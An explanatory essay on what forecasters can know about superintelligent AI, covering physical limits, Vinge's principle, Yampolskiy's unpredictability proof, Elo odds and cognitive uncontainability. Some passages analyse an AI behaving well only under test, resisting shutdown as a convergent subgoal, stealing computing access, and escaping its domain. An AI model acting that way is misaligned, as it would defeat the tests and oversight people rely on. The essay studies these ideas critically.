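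Clarke admitted that nobody had direct evidence that radio waves could travel between the ground and outer space. He suggested listening for echoes from the Moon, and US Army engineers detected them in January 1946.

NASA launched Syncom 3, the first satellite to stay above one point on the equator, in August 1964, almost nineteen years after Clarke's article. In American Heritage, Clarke dated the first use of his idea to December 1958, when President Eisenhower broadcast a message by satellite, but that satellite was in a low orbit.

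Clarke was less successful at predicting what people would build. His station had living quarters for a crew and a steam engine heated by mirrors, though he mentioned that photoelectric devices might do better. Syncom 3 was uncrewed and ran on solar cells. Nothing in the physics ruled out the crewed version, but engineers found a cheaper one. He also expected atomic-powered rockets within about twenty years, with exhaust about a thousand times faster than that of chemical rockets. American engineers tested nuclear rocket engines on the ground in that time, but the exhaust was only about twice as fast as a chemical rocket's, and no such rocket has flown. Clarke had calculated the orbit and the power in detail, but he had no comparable design for the atomic rocket.

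### Adding assumptions about AI

In an essay, Epoch AI proposes using the same method to study what AI could build. The essay responds to claims like that of the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a vast population of superhuman AI agents would likely develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Such claims depend on how capable the AIs are and how hard the technology is to develop, and Epoch AI says people have neglected the second factor.

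The proposed procedure starts by defining a technology precisely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onward. The next step is to state assumptions about the AIs, such as how many there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. The last step is to estimate how long they would take to develop the technology or what resources they would need. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size on the scale of weeks.

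Epoch AI argues that people can work out some of what a superintelligence could do without knowing how to model one, even though it might think of things that people could not. Suppose someone shows that a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years. A billion much smarter AIs could then build it too, even if nobody can say how.

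The reply works if the smarter AIs can do everything that the others can and have the same laboratories, materials and energy. The first condition can fail, because a system that far exceeds people in most fields could still be worse than a good technician at getting an essential instrument to work. The reply also can't show that a technology is out of reach, since smarter AIs might build what the billion expert-level AIs could not. Epoch AI accepts this, and says that a negative result would at least show which capabilities the disagreement depends on.

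Epoch AI warns in its essay that it selected its examples of success, Tsiolkovsky and Clarke, to make its point, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

### Limits on any designer

The speed of light is the simplest upper bound. A signal to Clarke's satellite and back travels at least 71,572 km, which takes light 0.24 seconds. A superintelligence could design a far better satellite, but it could not remove this delay from a call that goes through that orbit.

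Rolf Landauer of IBM showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer running on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Present chips use thousands of times more energy per operation than this minimum. Colder surroundings lower the minimum, and a computation that erases nothing avoids it in principle. Landauer's limit therefore lets a forecaster rule out very little that anyone wants from a computer.

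Chaos limits prediction. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in the first measurement is *e*₀, the error after time *t* is roughly

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ exp(λ*t*),

where λ measures how fast errors grow. Suppose a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches *E*. Solving for *t* gives the time until then:

*t* = (1/λ) ln(*E*/*e*₀).

Making the first measurement a thousand times more accurate reduces *e*₀ to *e*₀/1000 and lengthens the prediction time by ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. This gain is about ten error-doubling times, however accurate the earlier measurement was. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, a thousandfold improvement would add about twenty days, and a further thousandfold improvement would add only another twenty. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow fastest, so the gains are smaller.

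Suppose each bounce of a pinball multiplies the error in its predicted position by ten. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then grows to a centimetre in eight bounces. To predict many more bounces, a superintelligence would have to know the ball's starting position to much less than the width of an atom. Better instruments can't provide that precision, because atoms themselves are subject to quantum uncertainty.

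So people can know that a superintelligence could not tell them today whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon in ten years. But this limits what it could achieve less than it seems. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that predicting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements, but points out that this does not show that humans are anywhere near the limit. An agent can also act while events unfold, as a good pinball player does when she watches the ball and corrects its course before the errors grow. And some goals don't require a forecast at all. A superintelligence could keep a crowd dry by putting up a roof, without knowing whether it would rain.

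### Allowed but out of reach

Even if a lower bound is correct, people may not be able to get from present tools to those the design requires. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, argued that people who learned to design proteins could use them to make machines that position reactive molecules with atomic precision. *Nanosystems* develops this into plans for nanofactories, which would assemble products from simple molecules. Open Philanthropy's notes of an interview with him, *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), include an example of the calculations. If parts one nanometre apart move through a device at 10 centimetres a second, the device can perform 100 million reactions a second.

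Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, thought such machines impossible. In 2001 he argued that a reaction involves many atoms at once, that the "fingers" needed to control them all would not fit into the space, and that the atoms would stick to the fingers. Later he argued that the machines would have to resemble enzymes, and so could work only in water. Drexler answered that chemists already used enzymes in other solvents. He also said he had never proposed the machine Smalley was criticising, one that could make anything. The two men published an exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003 but did not reach agreement.

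Living cells show that some molecular machines are possible, but not that the ones Drexler proposed are. The physicist Richard Jones, in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, accepts that machines can work at the scale of single molecules, because cells are full of them. But *NanoDebate* (2005) points out that the cell's machines are made of floppy materials and work amid constant random jostling, while Drexler's designs are stiff, like ordinary engineering on a tiny scale.

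A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the idea in 2006. According to Drexler's own summary, reproduced in The New Atlantis, the committee found that his analysis rested on accepted science but considered theoretical calculations insufficient. It thought error rates, among other things, were hard to predict. If a product takes a million steps and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, all of them succeed only about 37% of the time. If the chance is ten in a million, they all succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. A factory could check its work and include spare parts, but nobody can say how much checking it would need without knowing the error rate.

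Clarke's plan needed rockets only twice as fast as those already in the design stage, and he could compare his power figures with those of working transmitters. Drexler's case that nanofactories are possible is serious, but it relied on calculation for reactions that nobody had carried out in such a machine, so it sets a less firm lower bound than Clarke's.

In 2015 Drexler did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised effort might build one in that time. Nobody has built one since. In a more recent post, *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, he writes that the physical principles are straightforward but that "the chain of required developments remains long". He expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to determine how fast the work goes. If he is right, a superintelligence could shorten the wait a great deal, but it would help less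 if the slow part is running experiments to find which reactions work.

### Whether the known laws are complete

Upper bounds on technology are only as reliable as the physics used to calculate them. People in earlier centuries also thought they knew roughly how nature worked. A tenth-century builder could not have foreseen the air conditioner, because it depends on physical laws unknown to him. Important discoveries probably remain today as well.

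New physics rarely overturns old results in the conditions where people have tested them. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but engineers can still use Newton's formula to find the radius of a geostationary orbit. Chemistry is especially well tested. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms but don't change the nuclei. Lead has 82 protons in its nucleus and gold has 79, so no mixture of ordinary chemicals will turn lead into gold, however clever the chemist. An undiscovered law that allowed this would also have to leave the results of millions of ordinary reactions unchanged.

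Chemical reactions cannot turn lead into gold, but particle accelerators can, by knocking three protons out of the nucleus, though only in amounts far too small to see. Alchemists were wrong to expect this from chemistry, but it would also have been wrong to conclude that lead can never become gold. A forecaster who uses a well-tested law to reject an outcome needs to check that the law covers every way of producing it.

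The absence of visible alien civilisations is also some evidence against faster-than-light travel. If such travel were possible, some older civilisation might have discovered it and arrived here. The volume of space that travellers can reach in a given time grows with the cube of their speed, so at ten times the speed of light, visitors could have reached us by now from about a thousand times as many stars as at light speed. With so many more possible origins, it is harder to explain why no visitors have come.

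The absence of alien visitors is weak evidence that faster-than-light travel is impossible, because there may be no other civilisations. Their absence would be puzzling even if they could only travel slower than light. Epoch AI describes work by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who argued from known physics that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. Whatever explains why no other civilisation has done this may also explain why none has arrived faster than light. The argument also applies only to technologies that would be noticeable from far away, so it gives no reason to doubt that a superintelligence could find a new way to store energy or cure a disease.

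### Whether people have already thought of its power stations

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a forum essay, tentatively predicts from physical limits that whatever energy technology a superintelligence builds, "it will be something that humans had at least considered". The energy must come from somewhere, and the essay lists the Sun, the Earth and the Moon as sources, including the nuclear fuel they supply. Any heat engine a superintelligence builds must also obey the Carnot limit, which says that the share of heat an engine can turn into work is at most 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*c and *T*h are the absolute temperatures of its cold and hot sides. With steam at 600°C and surroundings at 20°C, the limit is 66%.

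The same reasoning would have failed in the 19th century. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated the age of the Sun from the energy sources he knew of. The largest he could find was the heat released as matter fell together under gravity, and he concluded that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old. It has lasted that long because it runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had thought of. Kelvin was right that energy is conserved, but his list of sources was incomplete, as he acknowledged it might be.

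A surprise on that scale now seems much less likely. Fusing hydrogen into helium yields about 20 million times as much energy per kilogram as burning coal, by converting 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass into energy. If Einstein's relation between mass and energy holds, no fuel can convert more than 100% of its mass, so even a fuel that nobody has imagined could yield at most about 140 times as much energy per kilogram as fusion.

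Drexler writes in *Drexler's Law* that technology "evolves toward limits set by physical law". If so, a superintelligence's most advanced power stations might be easier to foresee than its first ones, because they would be closer to limits that people can already calculate.

So the essay's claim is probably right about where the energy would come from, but it is weaker than it seems, because "considered" can mean only "named". People have considered fusion power for decades, so the claim would hold even for a reactor that confined its fuel in a way no physicist has thought of. A person could foresee fusion power and still be unable to devise that method, or to recognise it from the plans.

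Energy is also a favourable case, because a few conserved quantities determine much of what is possible. Drug design is harder, though it depends on the same well-tested chemistry. Drexler told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that trial and error tended to work better there than designing drugs by calculation. Chemists could rule out a drug that turned lead into gold, but they had to test most molecules to find out whether they would cure a disease.

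## Predicting that a stronger agent will succeed without predicting its moves

Physics rules out some of what a superintelligence might do but leaves it many options, and a forecaster would like to know which of them it will take. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge met a version of this problem in the 1960s. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in the magazine *Analog* in 1966, is about a chimpanzee with human-level intelligence and a wireless link to an enormous database. The natural sequel would have been about the first human to receive the same improvements, but Vinge never wrote it. When he tried something similar, *Analog*'s editor, John Campbell, rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

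Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, extended the problem from one character to the whole future. He said that writers who tried to work out where technology would lead increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He placed the wall at the arrival of minds more intelligent than people, an event he called the Singularity and expected between 2005 and 2030.

He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is like a person's but faster, while a strongly superhuman one is also better in some other way that he found hard to describe. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight, and he clearly thought it would not.

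### From "unknowable" to "less understandable"

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson gathered responses to Vinge's idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Of the 34 people he invited to comment, 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and a two-week debate on a mailing list followed. The most common complaint was about Vinge's claim that the world after the Singularity would be unknowable.

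Nick Bostrom pointed out that this is a strong claim, because if nobody can know anything about that world, nobody can know how present actions will affect it, and there is no reason to try to make it go well. He thought people could predict some things with reasonable confidence. For example, a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and if several of them competed, economics would explain some of their behaviour.

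The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and argued that predicting something only requires giving some possibilities a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 American election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. By this standard, anyone who rules out faster-than-light signals has already predicted something about a world run by AI. But a forecaster could meet this low standard and still have no idea what daily life in that world would be like.

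Vinge had compared people's understanding of superhuman minds to a goldfish's understanding of people. Hanson objected that a goldfish fails to understand people because it lacks abstract thought, which people have. The programmer Hal Finney (1998) argued that even insects do better than the comparison suggests. A butterfly knows nothing about human thoughts, but it avoids large animals, which protects it from people who want to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have done well by living alongside humans. People might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without understanding them.

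Finney's butterflies inherited their caution from ancestors that survived encounters with large animals, but people lack this advantage because nobody has survived an encounter with a superintelligence and learned from it. Inherited caution also protects insects only from dangers like those their ancestors met, so a cockroach that runs from footsteps will still eat poisoned bait.

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was plausible within years if technical progress continued, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said his intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He could even imagine a superhuman mind whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but whose unconscious processing gave it extraordinarily good intuition.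 He had once suggested that after the Singularity, any goal would be attainable if people could state it and objectively measure success, but he now granted that Nielsen had found clear goals that are unattainable. One was a machine that copies unknown quantum states, which physicists had shown in 1982 to be impossible. Vinge's earlier suggestion was wrong because people can specify an outcome without knowing whether it is possible.

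In *Singularity*, a post on the mailing list, Hanson (1998) found it hard to object much to the phrase "qualitatively less understandable" and turned to how soon and how fast the changes would come. Nine days later, Vinge (1998) repeated the two claims in *Singularity* and added that he liked to speculate about the world after the Singularity, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so.

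### A proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence

Vinge's principle is the claim that one cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, since doing so would require being as smart. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI safety website Arbital, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making the same moves.

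The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this idea into a proof by contradiction. In numbered lines, it runs:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then she can make the same decisions.
3. So she is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

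The step from line 2 to line 3 ignores time. In a comment on Arbital's page, a reader asks whether a person could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its moves. In principle a person could, even with no talent for chess. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. At one position a minute, without sleep, the person would need about 68,000 years to predict a single move.

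The reader wondered whether this means Deep Blue is just faster than people, not more intelligent. If speed counts as intelligence, she can predict an agent smarter than herself given enough time, and the proof fails. Otherwise, Deep Blue may not be smarter than she is, and the proof does not apply to it. Requiring her to predict as quickly as the superintelligence decides would repair the proof but weaken its conclusion.

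A novelist can spend months on a deduction that her detective makes in a few seconds, so the detective can seem cleverer than she is. She also invented the crime, so she knows the answer before the detective starts. Campbell's letter was therefore too pessimistic about weakly superhuman characters. A mind like a person's that ran a million times faster would do in one minute what takes a person nearly two years, and an author with enough time could write some of that thinking. But if Vinge was right about the dog, more time would not be enough for an author to write a strongly superhuman character.

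A person can also learn a decision in advance without working it out herself. When chess players adjourned a game overnight, one of them wrote down the next move and sealed it in an envelope. An arbiter who held the envelope up to the light could have predicted a grandmaster's move perfectly. An AI's developers can similarly predict its decisions by running a copy of it in a test, although the copy may behave differently if the test differs from the real situation.

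The proof also does not show that every decision is unpredictable, only that the person will get some of them wrong. Line 1 has to mean that she can predict all the superintelligence's decisions, because predicting a few would not make her as smart as it is. If a chess program's king is in check and there is only one legal reply, a beginner who knows the rules can predict the move with certainty. Yampolskiy accepts that people could do better than chance, but concludes that they cannot predict a superintelligence's specific actions "precisely and consistently".

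In a simple enough game, people can predict even a stronger agent's moves. In tic-tac-toe, if the first player takes a corner, the second must take the centre or lose against good play. A child who knows this can predict the reply of any superintelligence that is trying not to lose. If the first player takes the centre, the second must take a corner, though the child can't predict which one. Arbital therefore limits Vinge's principle to domains too complicated for perfect play.

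Tic-tac-toe also counts against a rule of thumb in Yampolskiy's paper that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. A toddler learning the game may put his mark anywhere, so he is harder to predict than a superintelligence.

The principle holds up much better in chess, because neither people nor programs can play perfectly. Someone who sees only the board and has no more time than the program cannot consistently predict the program's moves unless she plays about as well. She may still be able to predict who will win.

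### Limits on predicting any program

Yampolskiy relates his proof to two older ideas about computer programs. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs show a given behaviour, such as printing the number 1, and others don't, no single method can decide for every program whether it will show that behaviour. Such a method could be used to tell whether any given program will eventually stop, a problem Alan Turing had proved unsolvable in 1936. One could remove the program's instructions for printing, add an instruction at the end to print 1, and use the method to check whether the new program ever prints 1.

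Rice's theorem applies to programs in general, whether or not they are smarter than the person studying them. For any proposed method there is a program on which it fails, and that program need not be good at anything else. A superintelligence that ran on a computer would face the same limit when it studied programs written by people. The theorem still allows particular programs to be predicted. A program whose only instruction is to print 1 is easy to predict, and if a program has to choose a chess move within three minutes, anyone with a copy and a similar computer can learn the move by running it for three minutes.

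The other idea is computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's name for cases where the only way to find out what a process will do is to go through every step. Some of his best-known examples are extremely simple. In Rule 30, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends only on the current colours of that cell and its two neighbours. The whole rule fits in a table of eight lines, but a row that starts with one black cell soon produces a pattern that looks random. So a process can be hard to predict without being smarter than the person trying to predict it.

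A process may also be irreducible in its details but not in its general course. Yampolskiy describes work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible systems can be predicted without tracking the small details.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved a more relevant result in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a program can generate, and measured the complexity of each by the length in bits of the shortest such program. A predictor is also a program, and it guesses each digit from the ones before it. It has learned a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

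Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*. For any predictor *p*, his proof constructs a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what *p* predicts from the digits before it, so *p* is wrong every time. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of *p* and a fixed number of extra bits, *c*, to reverse its guesses. If the complexity of *p* were *n* − *c* or less, the sequence would therefore have a complexity of at most *n*, and *p* would have failed to learn a sequence it was supposed to learn.

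This adds to Yampolskiy's proof by replacing "smart" with an exactly defined quantity and by allowing the predictor to take any length of time over each guess. Legg also showed that, beyond some level of complexity, a given system of mathematical axioms cannot prove that any particular predictor is this powerful, even though such predictors exist.

But greater complexity doesn't imply greater intelligence. A program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game. No computer could finish the search, but the program would fit on a few pages, making it less complex than a list of a million random digits. The sequence in Legg's proof isn't intelligent either. A child can defeat a superintelligence's prediction in the same way if she hears it first and does the opposite.

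The theorem also concerns predictors that have to learn every sequence up to some complexity. A much simpler predictor can learn a particular, very complex sequence. If a sequence is a million random digits followed by endless 0s, a predictor that always guesses 0 will make many mistakes in the first million digits and none after that. So Legg's theorem shows that people have no general method for predicting every system more complex than they are, but it doesn't establish how well they could predict a particular AI.

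### The same odds on every move

White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game. Suppose a spectator gives each a 5% chance of being Deep Blue's choice, and another player, RandomBlue, chooses by rolling a 20-sided die. The spectator has the same beliefs about the first move in both cases. If RandomBlue keeps picking moves at random, using the odds she would give for Deep Blue in the same position, her predictions for the two players will match in every position. Yet she expects Deep Blue to beat nearly anyone and RandomBlue to lose to any competent player.

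A simplified version of chess shows how both beliefs can be reasonable. Suppose that on each of 40 turns there are 20 legal moves, that ten are safe and ten lose the game, and that the spectator cannot tell which are which. RandomBlue has a 50% chance of choosing a safe move each turn, so its chance of getting through the game is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Suppose also that Deep Blue always knows which moves are safe and picks one of them. From the spectator's point of view, any given move has a 50% chance of being safe, and if it is safe, Deep Blue has a one in ten chance of choosing it. The spectator should therefore give each move a 5% chance of being Deep Blue's choice, the same as for RandomBlue.

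So the spectator expects Deep Blue's choice, but not RandomBlue's, to depend on whether the move is safe. Her odds on the individual moves do not show this difference, because they contain no information about which moves are safe.

The spectator can predict who will win without predicting the moves, even though the moves determine the winner. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, explains that the rules of chess settle what can follow from every move, but nobody can trace all of it. If the spectator could, she would know which ten moves were safe, and she would no longer give Deep Blue a 5% chance of playing each of the others.

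Vingean uncertainty is being in the spectator's position, unsure of a smarter agent's moves while being confident of the outcome they lead to. It changes how she should react to a surprise. Suppose she thinks a certain queen sacrifice has a 2% chance of being a good move. She also thinks that Deep Blue would play it half the time if it were good, and once in a thousand times if it were bad. Before the move, she gives it a probability of

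0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.01098,

or about 1.1%. If Deep Blue then plays it, the chance that it is a good move rises to 0.01/0.01098, or about 91%. RandomBlue would also play it about 1.1% of the time, but then the chance that it is good would stay at 2%, and she should expect the game to end sooner.

### How sure one can be of the winner

The spectator's confidence in the result should depend on how much better one player is than the other. Chess players measure this with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If the stronger player's rating is *D* points higher, her expected score in a game is

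*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected points in 10,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.909 | 909 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 99 |
| 1,600 | 0.9999 | 1 |

Each extra 400 points in the rating gap multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it isn't the same as the chance of winning. A score of about 0.91 could come from winning 91% of games and losing the rest, or from winning 82% and drawing 18%.

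Ratings come mostly from games between players who are fairly close in strength, and the formula assumes that the same pattern continues at larger gaps, where there is little evidence. Extending the table therefore doesn't establish that an AI rated thousands of points higher would be practically certain to win. Even testing the table's last row would take many tens of thousands of games between two players 1,600 points apart, because the weaker one should score only about one point in every 10,000 games.

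When the rating gap is large, rare accidents also affect the weaker player's score more than chess skill does. Suppose the stronger player is a computer that crashes and forfeits one game in a thousand. The weaker player then gets about 11 points in 10,000 games instead of one, and making the computer better at chess would hardly change this. Ratings can also mislead across groups of players, because the rating a program earned mainly against other programs may not be comparable with a human's.

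There is also a limit to what skill can achieve. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If so, a player who never made a losing mistake would draw every game against an equally careful opponent, even a superintelligence. Many children already play tic-tac-toe this well.

Tasks outside games usually have no equivalent of a rating. For example, nobody has a score for how much better one agent is than another at reforming a tax system, and there are too few repeated attempts to calculate one.

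### What it takes to predict the outcome

The page by If Anyone Builds It uses Stockfish 17, a free chess program much stronger than any human, as a model for AI in the real world. The page argues that as an AI gets smarter, its exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goal. In the chess example, predicting success depends on knowing the program's goal, having evidence that it is more skilled than its opponent, and knowing that the outcome is within its reach.

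If someone changed Stockfish so that it tried to lose, its skill would make a loss more likely. People know that the ordinary version tries to win because they can read its instructions and have watched it play. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee the moves of a program that played better than they did, but they had chosen how it would evaluate positions. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who write that people may be able to predict the result of running a smarter agent "by inspecting its design".

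The goals of present AI systems are harder to inspect because the systems get most of their behaviour from training. Nobody writes the goals in, so developers have to infer them from how the systems behave, including in tests. An AI that pursued a different goal only outside the tests could pass all of them. The developers would then be right to expect it to succeed, but wrong about its goal.

The goal also has to be definite, as checkmate is. Yampolskiy mentions "make the world better" as a goal that people may know only in the abstract. Someone who learned that a superintelligence had this goal could predict little about the result. Even with a definite goal, she could predict only the part of the result that the goal describes. If a superintelligence set out to eliminate malaria, she might be confident that malaria would disappear, but she would not know what else would change, because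 the superintelligence could use a vaccine or drain every wetland where mosquitoes breed.

Yampolskiy writes that Deep Blue's developers could predict only that it would try to win, "and win it did". They had less reason to expect a win than this suggests, because Deep Blue had lost a match to Kasparov by four points to two in 1996. It won the 1997 match by 3.5 to 2.5, a score that, taken alone, would correspond to an advantage of only about 58 rating points. The developers could have been almost certain that Deep Blue would beat a beginner, but they could predict neither the moves nor the winner when it played Kasparov.

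The opponent also matters outside chess. A superintelligence competing with people might be very likely to get what it wants, but if two equally capable ones wanted incompatible things, a spectator would have no reason to expect one to win rather than the other. The spectator could still rule out outcomes that neither wanted and both could easily prevent.

Finally, the outcome has to be possible. With only a king left, Stockfish cannot checkmate anyone. When an outcome is possible but not easy, it can be hard to tell whether the stronger agent will succeed. Stockfish without its queen would still beat most amateurs. Whether it would beat a particular grandmaster depends on whether the difference in skill outweighs the loss of the queen, which people can find out by having the two play. For an AI trying to cure a disease, one thing nobody knows yet is how hard the disease is to cure.

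Vingean uncertainty therefore still allows some foresight, so people can know something about a smarter agent. But in chess, people already know the goal, the record of past games and the rules that determine what is possible, and they rarely know all three outside games.

### When the goal is unknown

An observer can sometimes predict part of what an agent will do without knowing its goal, because very different goals can require the same intermediate steps. If a person in central London wants to fly to New York, Tokyo or Sydney, an observer who doesn't know which can still guess that she will probably go to Heathrow Airport first.

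Writers on AI call such intermediate aims convergent subgoals, or convergent instrumental goals. Energy, money, information and computing power are useful for most goals an AI might have. Staying in operation is useful too, because an AI can't work towards its goal after somebody switches it off. Keeping the goal unchanged usually also helps, because an AI that has been given a new goal would stop working towards the old one.

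People can also reason in the other direction, inferring from an object that some intelligence designed it. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's example of people finding a giant alien machine. They might have no idea what it was for, but if it had metal pipes, they could guess that it needed something rigid to hold its shape, and if it had superconducting cables, that it was moving electricity efficiently. They could recognise these parts as good ways of doing things that many different machines have to do.

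Bostrom's forecast that a superintelligence would spread through space rests on similar reasoning. Whether it wanted to study mathematics or to make as many happy beings as possible, it could use the matter and energy of other stars. The forecast is much less secure if the goal is limited, because a superintelligence that only wanted to keep one city's trains running on time would have little use for those resources.

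Yampolskiy goes too far when he claims that instrumental goals "are universal" and that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them. An AI whose only goal was to shut itself down as soon as possible would have no reason to protect itself. Other AIs might want more resources but decide not to seize them because doing so would take too long or provoke resistance. If energy would help an agent, it has a reason to get some, but whether it tries depends on what else it wants and what it would lose by trying.

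A forecast based on convergent subgoals therefore needs an estimate of which goals are likely. If nine out of ten plausible goals would lead an AI to resist being switched off, and each is equally probable, there is a 90% chance that it will resist. But nobody has a list of plausible goals with reliable probabilities. Bostrom suggested starting from the values of the people who build the first superintelligence, since they would have some influence over what it wants, but he added that they might mistakenly give it values they never intended. He noted that even someone who knew its values might not be able to work out what a world that satisfied them would look like.

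Convergent subgoals also help much more in predicting what an agent will try to get than in predicting how it will try to get it. A chess player who doesn't know her opponent's plan can expect him to bring out his knights and bishops and protect his king, because these moves help nearly every plan. Similarly, a person might correctly predict that an AI will try to get more computing power. She might imagine it buying computers, stealing access to them or persuading somebody to lend them, but the AI could use a method she hasn't thought of.

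## Plans that a weaker mind would not recognise as working

Someone who hasn't thought of a method may still be able to judge it when shown it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives an example where seeing the method is not enough. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could have understood a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces. But he would not have expected an air conditioner to work if he had seen only a sketch of it, with no explanation and no chance to try it.

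An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. It is strongly uncontainable if it has methods that they would not recognise as working even if they saw them in advance. Arbital attributes strong uncontainability to facts that the agent knows and people don't.

### The air conditioner

The medieval householder can name the outcome he wants, a cool house, and can judge it possible because cellars stay cool in summer. He can also think of methods, such as storing winter ice or moving somewhere colder.

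The blueprint shows him a closed loop of fluid-filled pipe, partly inside the house and partly outside. One common fluid, R-134a, boils at about 5°C at 3.5 times atmospheric pressure, and at about 50°C at 13 times atmospheric pressure. The pressure in the indoor pipe is low, so the liquid boils and takes heat from the room. A compressor then squeezes the vapour to the higher pressure, which makes it hotter than the outside air even on a summer afternoon. In the outdoor pipe, the vapour loses heat to the air and turns back into liquid. A narrow valve then lets the liquid back into the low-pressure indoor pipe.

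The householder may know that evaporation cools things, because people in hot countries kept water cool in porous jars. But he doesn't know that a liquid's boiling point depends on its pressure, or that electricity can turn a motor. Without those facts, the design looks foolish, because nothing cold goes into the loop and the compressor, its main working part, makes the fluid hotter.

So he didn't think of the air conditioner, or recognise it when he saw the plan. He would probably have understood it if someone had explained it. A teacher could compress air quickly in a tube until it lit some tinder, let him feel compressed air cool as it escaped, and build the explanation from there. Whether there are ideas that a human could not understand after any amount of teaching is a separate question.

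Someone who has to approve an AI's plans can check a plan that she simply hadn't thought of. If she can't tell whether a plan would work, though, she probably can't tell what else it would do. An explanation might help, but only if it is true, and she may be unable to check that.

### Where an agent can be uncontainable

How well people can contain an agent's strategies depends on the domain it acts in. A rich domain is one too large and irregular for people to search fully or bound with confidence. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because a child can learn every line that matters. Chess and chemistry are far too large to search fully, though the rules of chess and the laws of physics still rule out some results.

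A chess game between two people in a room gives the players many more options than the same game on paper. A player could annoy her opponent, bribe the arbiter or switch two pieces while nobody was looking. Arbital gives an extreme case, in which a tic-tac-toe program uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. Nearly every practical problem is like the game in the room, because the things involved also interact with many other things. An agent can therefore be strongly uncontainable in one domain and easy to contain in another.

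Board games on paper are still a useful test because everyone knows all the rules. An expert who fails to recognise a good move already has the facts she needs and has only failed to work out what follows from them.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, played five games of Go against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players had long believed that a stone placed there so early gives the opponent too much territory along the side.

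*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol as exceptionally strong and novel, and notes that it surprised both Lee and the commentators. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, found it very strange. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. DeepMind later said AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000.

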